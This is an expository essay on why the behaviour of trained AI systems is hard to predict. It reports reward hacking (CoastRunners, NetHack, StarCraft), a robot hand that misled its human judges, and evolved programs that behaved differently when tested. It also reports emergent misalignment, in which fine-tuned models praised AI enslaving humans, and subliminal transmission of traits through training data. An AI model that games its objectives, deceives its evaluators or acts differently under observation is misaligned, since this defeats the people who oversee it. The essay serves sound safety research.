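They also proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Therefore, if a network can produce a forbidden output, there is a short piece of evidence for this that a computer can check quickly. But a fast method for finding such evidence in every network would also give fast methods for a huge family of other hard problems, for which nobody has found one.

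ReLU units can encode such puzzles. Let a, b and c each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A network built from pieces like this can test whether a proposed solution satisfies a long list of logical conditions. Determining whether any input makes the network output "all satisfied" is then as hard as solving the puzzle.

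Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the 2017 proof. That proof used an input that produces the forbidden output as evidence, without showing that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern as evidence, because once it is fixed, only an easy linear problem remains. They also showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with only one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output).

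NP-completeness describes the worst case. If no fast method exists, every method will be slow on some networks, but perhaps not on the ones engineers want to check. Katz and colleagues found that their algorithm could ignore many units, and they used it to prove several properties of the 300-unit aircraft networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) likewise notes that splitting a unit into its on and off cases is often unnecessary.

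One possible reason is that most patterns never occur. With two inputs, each unit in a single layer divides the plane of inputs with a straight line, and is on for inputs on one side and off for inputs on the other. Twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 regions, so at most 211 of the million patterns can occur. Deeper networks could produce far more patterns, but Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that they usually don't, before or after training. These findings are less reassuring for networks with many inputs, because a 20-unit layer with 20 or more inputs can produce all the million patterns, and Hanin and Rolnick counted patterns on two-dimensional slices through the inputs.

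### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their behaviour without going through almost as many steps of computation as the systems themselves.

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. If each cell copies the colour of its left neighbour at every step, the whole pattern moves one cell to the right each time, and anyone can work out where it will be after a million steps without tracing them. In the automaton called rule 110, each cell looks at the colours of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. It turns white if these are all black, all white, or black-white-white, and otherwise it turns black. This rule is hardly more complicated, but nobody knows a general shortcut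 for it, and it can carry out any computation. He points out that irreducibility becomes undecidability if we ask about the final outcome after unlimited time, such as whether a pattern will ever die out.

Complexity theorists have proved that some problems need long computations however cleverly anyone programs them. But it is very hard to prove that a particular system has no shortcut, and Wolfram writes only that one of his examples "appears to be" irreducible. Failing to find a shortcut is much weaker evidence than proving that none exists.

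Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* connects irreducibility with both machine learning and biological evolution. Worden's *AI and World Models* (2026) makes a similar claim about language models. He argues that any theory of a large network would be a list of billions of connection weights, and that the list can predict an output only if someone runs the network on the exact input in question. He concludes that nobody can deduce any general property of the network, and that when it passes a test "it has only passed that test case, and nothing more".

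Worden compares such a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program gets 120 multiplications right, he says, we know that it works for those 120 and might fail on any other. He is right that the tests don't support a property prediction, such as that every answer is correct, but he overlooks statistical prediction. If the 120 are a random sample, they are good evidence that the table is wrong for fewer than about 2.5 percent of multiplications, because a table with more errors would probably have failed at least once.

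Worden's claim that nobody can deduce general properties is also too strong, since Katz and colleagues proved some properties that hold over whole ranges of inputs. Their networks were tiny compared with a language model, so he may still be right about what is practical. But one of his reasons, that an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output, would apply to small networks too. An arbitrarily small change in the input can't cause a large change in the scores that a ReLU network calculates. The network's final choice can flip after a tiny change, but only where two scores are nearly equal.

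Even if a system is irreducible in detail, we may be able to predict what we care about. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10^25 gas molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but we can forecast the room's temperature without following them. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this idea on cellular automata. They grouped cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a simpler rule for the new cells. They found that irreducible automata can be predictable at this coarser level, and according to *Prediction* this is true even of rule 110.

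This is a good reply to the argument that irreducible detail makes all prediction hopeless, but a coarse description won't necessarily answer the question we have. The temperature of a room is an average over all its molecules, whereas a single harmful action by an AI system might depend on the details that a coarse description leaves out. Similarly, according to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers can extrapolate a neural network's average error across many orders of magnitude of size and computing power, but existing theory often can't specify when the network will be reliable.

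### Is it impossible to contain a superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to AI safety. It describes a guard that examines a program and the state of the world, blocks the program if running it would harm people, and otherwise lets it run. It then describes a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program and then carries out a procedure that harms people. HaltHarm does harm only if the other program halts, so, as in the squaring proof, a guard that always judged correctly would solve the halting problem.

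The proof shows that no guard can judge every program. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues had to assume that any superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input. They concluded that containing such a machine is "incomputable".

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, disputed this conclusion in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It pointed out that engineers study particular programs and don't have to judge arbitrary ones. They can also choose to build programs that are easier to analyse. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes is predictable. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

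CSER also argued that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, even if it surpasses people at everything they routinely do. The work of Lewandowski and colleagues gives Alfonseca and colleagues some support here, because if even an untrained network in a loop can carry out any computation, it may be hard to build a capable system that lacks that ability. But a system that can run any program doesn't necessarily run arbitrary ones. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also follow any program, and CSER notes that people choose which programs to follow for a reason.

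Alfonseca and colleagues considered and rejected restricting the kinds of program, partly because people would write a superintelligence in a programming language that can express any computation. This is a weak reason, since such a language can also express the "I am not dangerous" program. They also granted that approximate methods could make the guard's error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

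Their guard also has to let every harmless program run. A more cautious guard could block any program it can't prove safe. It would never let a harmful program through, provided its proofs rested on a correct description of the world, but it would block some harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule out such a guard, but it leaves open whether the guard would ever approve a program worth running, which matters much more in practice.

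To show how hard it is to tell whether even a small program will halt, Alfonseca and colleagues cited machines with only five internal states. About 40 of these seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the question for every five-state machine and verified the proof with the Coq proof assistant. Its members used different methods for different kinds of machine, which the halting theorem allows.

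CSER accepted that complex programs can still be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences. Its reply is less reassuring for learned systems than for hand-written ones, because it relies on designers choosing which program to build, and nobody directly chooses the parameters of a trained network.

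## What does training leave undecided about a system's behaviour?

The people who train a system choose its examples and its objective, but these choices mostly determine how the system behaves on those examples. Many different sets of parameters can fit the examples equally well and still produce different behaviour on other inputs.

Suppose the learned robot's camera picture is reduced to two numbers, x₁ for how dark the thing ahead is and x₂ for how wide it is. The robot calculates the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and turns away if it is above 0.5. In the room where the programmer collected the pictures, every obstacle happened to be both dark and wide, so both numbers were 1. Both were 0 for clear floor. The driver turned at every obstacle, so training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ to bring the score for obstacles to 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 do this exactly.

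Which two the robot ends up with depends on where training starts. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every picture, a small change in either weight has the same effect on the error, and the adjustment rule therefore moves both weights by the same amount:

| Starting weights | Weights after training | Score for a dark, wide sofa | Score for a pale, wide sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
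| 0 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Neither robot makes errors on the pictures, but one has learned to avoid dark things and drives into the pale sofa, while the other has learned to avoid wide things and turns away. The programmer can't tell from the pictures which robot they will get, because none shows a pale sofa. The training code doesn't help either, since it only instructs the computer to start from random numbers. With two weights, the programmer could tell by looking at the finished robot, but a modern network has billions of weights, and they aren't labelled "darkness" or "width".

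Deep Blue's programmers were better placed, because they had written down its criterion for choosing a move. The learned robot's programmer also wrote down a criterion, the error, but training uses it to choose weights, and it plays no part once the robot is driving. What the robot then steers by is a by-product that nobody wrote down. If we don't know what a system's choices are in effect aimed at, we can't be confident about the result either, as Yudkowsky was about reaching the airport. (Reward hacking is a separate problem, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.)

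### Changing only the random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many systems that do about equally well on fresh test data from the same source as the training data, but behave differently elsewhere.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar problem, in which the training data contain a misleading clue. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks did help on the training data, so we would expect every well-trained network to use them and to fail in the same way when they are missing. If a training process is underspecified, however, running it twice can produce networks that fail in different ways.

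Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two parameters: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data reveal only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.7 and D is 2, and also if β is 0.25 and D is 20. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 5 percent with the first pair and about 48 percent with the second. More early data of the same kind would barely help, but a doctor who knew how long patients stay infectious could tell which pair is right.

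D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks identically except for the random seed, the number that determines a program's supposedly random choices. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the altered photographs.

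The seed had less effect in some of the other tests. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only about 0.2 points. All 50 networks did far worse on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones, so a prediction of a large drop would have been right whatever the seed. But networks with similar average scores can make different errors. The average pair of networks gave different answers for 16 percent of the ordinary photographs and 51 percent of those showing objects in unusual settings.

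Some of the differences would matter to users. D'Amour and colleagues trained versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them did about equally well on the standard test. The researchers also measured whether each version treated job titles such as "a doctor" as more similar to "a man" or "a woman". The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Someone who tested only one version could have concluded that the method produces strong gender associations, or fairly weak ones.

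The problem persists in models built since 2020. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a speech-recognition model that differed only in their random seed. On test recordings similar to the training data, their error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a different collection of recordings, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the run that had done best on the first set did worst.

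### When behaviour fits two internal models

Testing a finished system in more situations can reveal some of these differences. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much an observer could predict about a system's behaviour in a new situation after watching it in a familiar one for as long as they liked. They assumed that the system acts on an internal model of how the world works, and showed that two such models can both fit everything the observer has seen yet lead to opposite actions in the new situation.

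Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and there are five equally common types of patient, though nobody can observe a patient's type. In the table, the first number in each pair is the result of treatment A and the second is the result of treatment B, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. P and Q are two models the AI might have learned.

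| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Results at usual pressure (P and Q agree) | P's forecast if pressure is fixed at 1 | Q's forecast if pressure is fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Now suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. If the AI has learned model P, it predicts average benefits of 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it chooses B. If it has learned Q, it predicts 0.8 and 0.4, so it chooses A. The models' predictions differ only for patients of types 2, 3 and 5, because those patients' blood pressure was always 0 in the data.

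An observer can still work out limits on the AI's expected benefit from A and B. In the data, 20 percent of all patients had a blood pressure of 1 and did well on A. Another 60 percent had a blood pressure of 0, and the data don't show how A would affect them if their blood pressure were 1. The AI's expected benefit from A must therefore be between 0.2 (if none of them would do well) and 0.8 (if all of them would). By the same reasoning, its expected benefit from B is between 0.4 and 1. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

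Bellot and colleagues proved that this holds in general. When a change fixes some variable at a known value, an observer can rule out an action if and only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other action. This is easier when the new situation was common in the data. If 90 percent of patients had had a blood pressure of 1, and the share of all patients who had that pressure and did well was 20 percent with A and 70 percent with B, the ranges would be 0.2 to 0.3 for A and 0.7 to 0.8 for B, so the observer would know that the AI will not choose A. Watching the AI in several different environments can also narrow the ranges. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can never rule out any action.

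The theorem generously assumes that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment and always chooses the action with the highest expected benefit, and that the observer knows what the AI counts as a benefit. The paper also considers an AI that has come to pursue some stand-in for the intended benefit. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the AI could make any choice in the new situation. Real learned systems may be harder to predict than the medical AI for this reason.

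In other respects, the theorem is too pessimistic. It covers every internal model that fits the data, however contrived and regardless of how likely training is to produce it. It also assumes that people can only observe the system. The doctors could give the AI made-up patients with a fixed blood pressure and see what it chooses, provided they had thought of the drug in advance.

### Emergent misalignment

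Sometimes nobody thinks of the right test because the change in behaviour has no obvious connection to the training. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that the researchers first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model further on a small set of new examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it.

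As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new programming tasks. But when asked about subjects other than programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave blatantly harmful advice or praised Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers did not want. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

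Betley and colleagues found nothing similar when they trained the model on secure code. The effect also did not appear when they trained it on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for the flaws, for example for teaching purposes. So the code alone can't explain the effect. They suggested that it depends on the intention the answers seem to show.

The discovery was partly an accident. According to *on emergent misalignment*, a commentary that quotes several of those involved, the team had trained the insecure models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own habits. When the team asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team investigated. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising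 each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence than most claims about what experts expected, because the team collected them before the experts knew which results were real.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate was only 6 percent, rather than 20 percent, on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got a stronger effect by fine-tuning small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A sceptical commenter replied that bad medical advice is much closer to other bad advice than bad code is. This is a reasonable point, but there is still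 a large gap between recommending the wrong vitamin and advising somebody to murder their husband, an example the researchers gave in reply.

Several explanations have some support. One is that the model had already learned from its original training text to imitate villains, and the insecure code made it do so more often. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of GPT-4o, identified patterns of activity inside the network that push it towards misaligned answers. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four other models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern in an ordinary model caused up to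 62 percent of its answers to be misaligned.

Nadaf extracted a similar pattern from a model before any fine-tuning, then blocked it while training the model on harmful data. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. But the blocked model didn't learn the narrow task either, so the rate may have fallen partly because the model had learned too little to overgeneralise. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the difference in this model's answers between training on insecure code and training on code with an educational purpose, which weakens the explanation based on intention.

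These accounts don't explain why training produces a broad change when a narrow one would fit the examples. A model could fit 6,000 pieces of insecure code by learning only to write insecure code or by learning to behave like a villain. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans suggests that the training rewards malice in one area and applies no pressure to stay aligned elsewhere. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work showing that the broad solution is easier for the model to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for runs that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. If the broad solution is easier to learn, emergent misalignment is less arbitrary than the differences between D'Amour's networks, because training tends to favour the same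 solution even though the examples allow either. Researchers might learn to predict that tendency.

Programmers can't yet reliably predict how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured how far eight kinds of bad behaviour increased, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. Part of the highest score may reflect lost ability, and the lowest may have arisen because the fine-tuning method reached less of that model. Domingues and colleagues also found that the eight questions usually used to test for such changes can miss them. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on those questions but showed a clear increase in discrimination.

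*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is more fragile than earlier reports implied. Its experiments at first seemed to show that a few good examples could correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this result was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad answers.

Further training can also leave misaligned behaviour that tests don't detect. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When they added an instruction that resembled the original programming data, it again gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the questions.

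### Subliminal learning

A developer could read the insecure code and see that something was wrong with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that training data can change a model's behaviour even when a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the data. They call this subliminal learning.

The experiment starts with two copies of the same model. The researchers instruct one copy, the teacher, to love owls, and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and punctuation. Then they fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining sequences and ask it for its favourite animal. The student answered "owl" 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction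 had no such effect.

Misalignment spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output, and trained a student on the rest. About 10 percent of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of ordinary teachers. When they trained a student on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, after filtering out wrong answers and any sign of misalignment, about 8 percent of its answers were misaligned.

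The effect disappears when the teacher and student come from different base models (the models that existed before anyone added the trait), unless those models closely match in behaviour. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, probably because they started from the same parameters. The failure between different base models suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls, since any capable model should have been able to pick one up. The student also didn't become fonder of owls when the researchers put the same sequences in its prompt instead of training it on them.

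Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher's training shifts its parameters slightly. The shift changes the teacher's answers about owls and also, very slightly, its number sequences. When the student learns to copy the sequences, training adjusts the same parameters to reproduce those slight differences. According to the theorem, a small enough step of this kind can't move the student away from the direction in which the teacher moved, whatever the task, and will almost always move it at least partly in that direction. In a model with different starting parameters, the same adjustments would have different effects.

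The theorem covers only one tiny step, and real fine-tuning takes many, so the theorem makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its size. In practice the size varies a lot. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight new kinds of task. When the teacher wrote summaries, though, the student almost always picked up a preference for whales but never one for giraffes. Nobody has explained the difference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student can also pick up a trait similar to the teacher's, such as a preference for a related colour.

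Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters. A July 2026 reply, cited in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), claims in its title that subliminal learning happens "at every rank", meaning with add-ons of every size, given suitable settings and enough data. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student trained only on random images, learning to copy some of the teacher's spare outputs, but it still became good at recognising digits if it had started with parameters matching the teacher's.

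*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) warns that ordinary checks of training data would miss such signals. A developer can't tell what the number sequences will teach just by reading them, because that depends on the parameters of the model that learns from them. Some researchers are therefore looking for warning signs in the adjustments that the data cause during training, an approach that *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies to emergent misalignment.

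## How have evolved and trained systems surprised their makers?

Researchers rarely study a surprise with a careful experiment, as they did with subliminal learning. Usually they fix the problem, rerun the experiment, and tell colleagues about it informally at conferences. Two groups have collected and published such stories.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 stories about evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a batch of random candidates, such as circuits, robot bodies or programs. It scores them, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and chose the 32 from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection.

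In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a collection that covers machine learning more widely, including AlphaGo's Move 37. Sixteen of its 26 accounts are new, and the rest come from interviews, papers and other public sources. The team asked publicly for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also approached researchers they thought had a suitable story.

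Both groups conclude that surprises are common. The stories are good evidence of what can happen, and many come from the people who did the work. But they don't show how common surprises are, because nobody counted the experiments without them and the editors chose the most striking cases. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey asking researchers how often their systems surprise them.

It is also hard to judge how surprising each result was. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, and ask readers to give the researchers some leeway. This is fair, although researchers also have a reason to exaggerate their surprise, since it makes a better story. Experts rated the emergent misalignment results in advance, which avoided both problems, but most of the stories in the collections depend on what researchers remember expecting.

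### Objectives that rewarded the wrong thing

In 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people who play it try to finish the race, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used these points as the objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

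This is a typical case of reward hacking. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each and takes 100 seconds to complete, so a boat that finishes the race earns 400 points. If circling past three targets takes 5 seconds, a boat that circles for 100 seconds earns 600 points.

A careful designer who noticed the lagoon and the reappearing targets could have done this calculation. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and they included the game in a set of tests without checking that assumption. Dharna and colleagues note that using a game's own score as the objective was standard practice.

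DeepMind (2020) traces the problem to rewards for intermediate steps, which can change the optimal behaviour unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives the boat points for gaining ground and takes away the same number when it loses that ground, so a full circle earns nothing. This would probably have stopped the circling, but it requires a measure of progress, which is much easier to write for a racecourse than for a polite conversation.

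An objective can put behaviours in the right order and still reward a system for becoming less useful. The mathematical paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* helps to explain why. Suppose the toy robot can stay where it is, stop just short of its dock, or reach the dock, and that these are worth 0, 1 and 10 to its owner. The objective scores them 0, 9 and 10, which is the right order. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between staying put and docking is worth 5 on average and also scores 5 on average. A robot that always stops short scores 9 but is worth only 1. If training turns the first robot into the second, its score rises but it becomes less useful.

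The paper proves that when a system can mix its behaviours at random in any proportion, this can always happen with two objectives that rank the mixtures differently, unless one of them gives every behaviour the same score. The theorem doesn't mean that training will go wrong. In the example, further training could still raise the score from 9 to 10 and produce a robot that docks. The paper also shows that if the system has only a finite set of behaviours to choose from, there are always useful pairs of objectives without this problem.

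Researchers who evolved simulated creatures repeatedly chose objectives that rewarded behavior they didn't want. In work from 1994, Karl Sims scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike movement, but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. According to Lehman and colleagues, he solved this by letting each body settle before measuring its speed.

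Peter Krcah built on Sims's work and tried to evolve creatures that could jump. He scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some grew into towers instead of jumping. Krcah could have foreseen this, since Sims's creatures had already exploited their height. He then changed the score to the distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. Some creatures grew a long pole with a heavy head on top, kicked off, and fell head first so that the foot of the pole swung up into the air. They scored nearly ten times as much as the earlier jumpers. This was harder to foresee, because the new score looked like a sensible fix for the old one.

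### Flaws in the simulator or the judge

A good objective doesn't help much if the program that calculates the score has a bug. In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software that would brake an aircraft landing on a carrier without putting too much stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the number for the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

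Programmers know about this kind of error, so a careful one could have guarded against it. Ordinary testing might still have missed it, because nobody would design a brake that used such enormous forces. The algorithm tried one because the scoring didn't rule it out.

A more capable system may find a flaw that weaker ones missed. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment with NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game, in which the task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. A new system succeeded 40 percent of the time, far more often than earlier ones, but it never left the first level. It found a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. This causes hallucinations, which make every monster's appearance change at random. Often, a monster next to the player eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle.

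Earlier systems had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that their system found it because it explored the game more deeply, guided by a language model's judgements of what counted as progress. Someone who had tested the game only with earlier systems would have had little reason to suspect the flaw.

People can be flawed judges too. One remedy OpenAI suggested after CoastRunners was to have people evaluate the system's behavior. In 2017, researchers tried this with a robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked closer to success. The system learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

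The designers could probably have foreseen this if they had asked what a single camera angle would hide. Their simple fix was to add visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth, and they reported that it worked. The CoastRunners remedy had nevertheless introduced a new kind of failure, since a system trained on human judgements can raise its score by misleading the people judging it.

### When the fix leads to another surprise

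The collections include both simple repairs that worked and repairs that only exposed another flaw:

| What the researchers wanted | What the system did | The fix | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that learn which foods are poisonous | Ignored the food and alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison always took turns | Present them in random order | The problem disappeared |
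| A player that explores the world of *Pokémon Red* | Stayed beside animated water and flowers, which kept earning rewards for unfamiliar images | Reward only larger changes in the image | The player explored the rest of the map |
| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Put all the atoms at the same point in space | Stop the atoms from overlapping | The new results broke another law of physics, and the physicists ended the project |
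| Two teams that play hide-and-seek | The hiders took hold of a wall and backed away forever behind it | Enclose the area and penalise leaving it | Seekers later rode around on boxes, and hiders pushed ramps out through the walls |

In the first two cases, the system depended on one feature of the set-up, so a single change was enough. The carbon and hide-and-seek simulators had several flaws, and when the researchers removed one, the search found another.

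Charles Ofria needed several attempts to fix a similar problem. He was studying small programs that copied themselves and mutated, and he wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster. His system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose, because some programs had evolved to stop copying whenever they received the inputs used in the test.

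Ofria made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. Programs then evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, at random. A program that used it half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could then outpace its ancestors. Ofria finally succeeded by recording copying speeds during normal running, instead of relying on a separate test where programs could behave differently, and deleting any program that was faster than its ancestors.

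Dharna and colleagues also describe a case in the war game StarCraft II in which researchers fixed one surprising behavior and then encountered another. The researchers rewarded teams of trained units for damaging the enemy, including its shields. Some shields recharge, so the units learned to let them recover and damage them again instead of winning the battle. After the researchers patched this, Dharna and colleagues write, the units learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's own computer player then took over and fought for them. The researchers prevented this by changing what happened at the area's boundary.

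The order of events is uncertain, though. Jakob Foerster, who supplied the account of the second trick, says it appeared in "the first experiments" without extra rewards for intermediate steps, so it may have had nothing to do with the shield patch. Krcah's and Ofria's experiments are better evidence that fixing an objective or a test can lead to a new surprise.

### Valid solutions that nobody had pictured

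In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections can be changed by software, and confined the circuit to a corner of 10 by 10 cells. After 5,000 generations, the circuit could tell the two signals apart perfectly.

Thompson had hoped for that result, but had not expected the circuit to work as it did. According to Lehman and colleagues, he switched off the parts with no connection to the main circuit, assuming that they did nothing, and the performance got worse. They attribute this to "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling", which hardly explains how the disconnected parts affected the circuit. The circuit also worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip.

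An engineer could have foreseen that a circuit evolved on one chip at one temperature might fail elsewhere, because the scoring didn't penalize such failures. Testing the candidates on several chips at different temperatures would have been an obvious precaution. Predicting which physical effects the circuit would use would have been much harder. Whether the circuit counts as a valid solution depends on its purpose. It did what Thompson asked, but a manufacturer couldn't have relied on copies of it working on other chips.

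The same freedom can produce a circuit that doesn't do its job. In a later experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady rhythm. They gave high scores to circuits whose signal stayed stable for a sample of two thousandths of a second. One circuit with a nearly perfect score turned out to be a radio receiver. It was amplifying signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to stay steady long enough to pass the test.

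Dharna and colleagues' collection includes a clearer success, a discovery in quantum optics. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from his laboratory's optical equipment and calculated their results. It kept useful arrangements as building blocks for later ones. Krenn was looking for complex forms of entanglement, in which the properties of separate particles are linked. In his simplified picture, a crystal produces two photons of the same colour, which can be any of three. With two crystals and two pairs of photons, Krenn expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, or a "9-dimensional" state.

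When Krenn came back a week later, the program had found a 10-dimensional state. He and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed several days to understand how. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal or the second produced all the photons, and the two possibilities were in quantum superposition. This made which crystal the photons came from another property that could be entangled.

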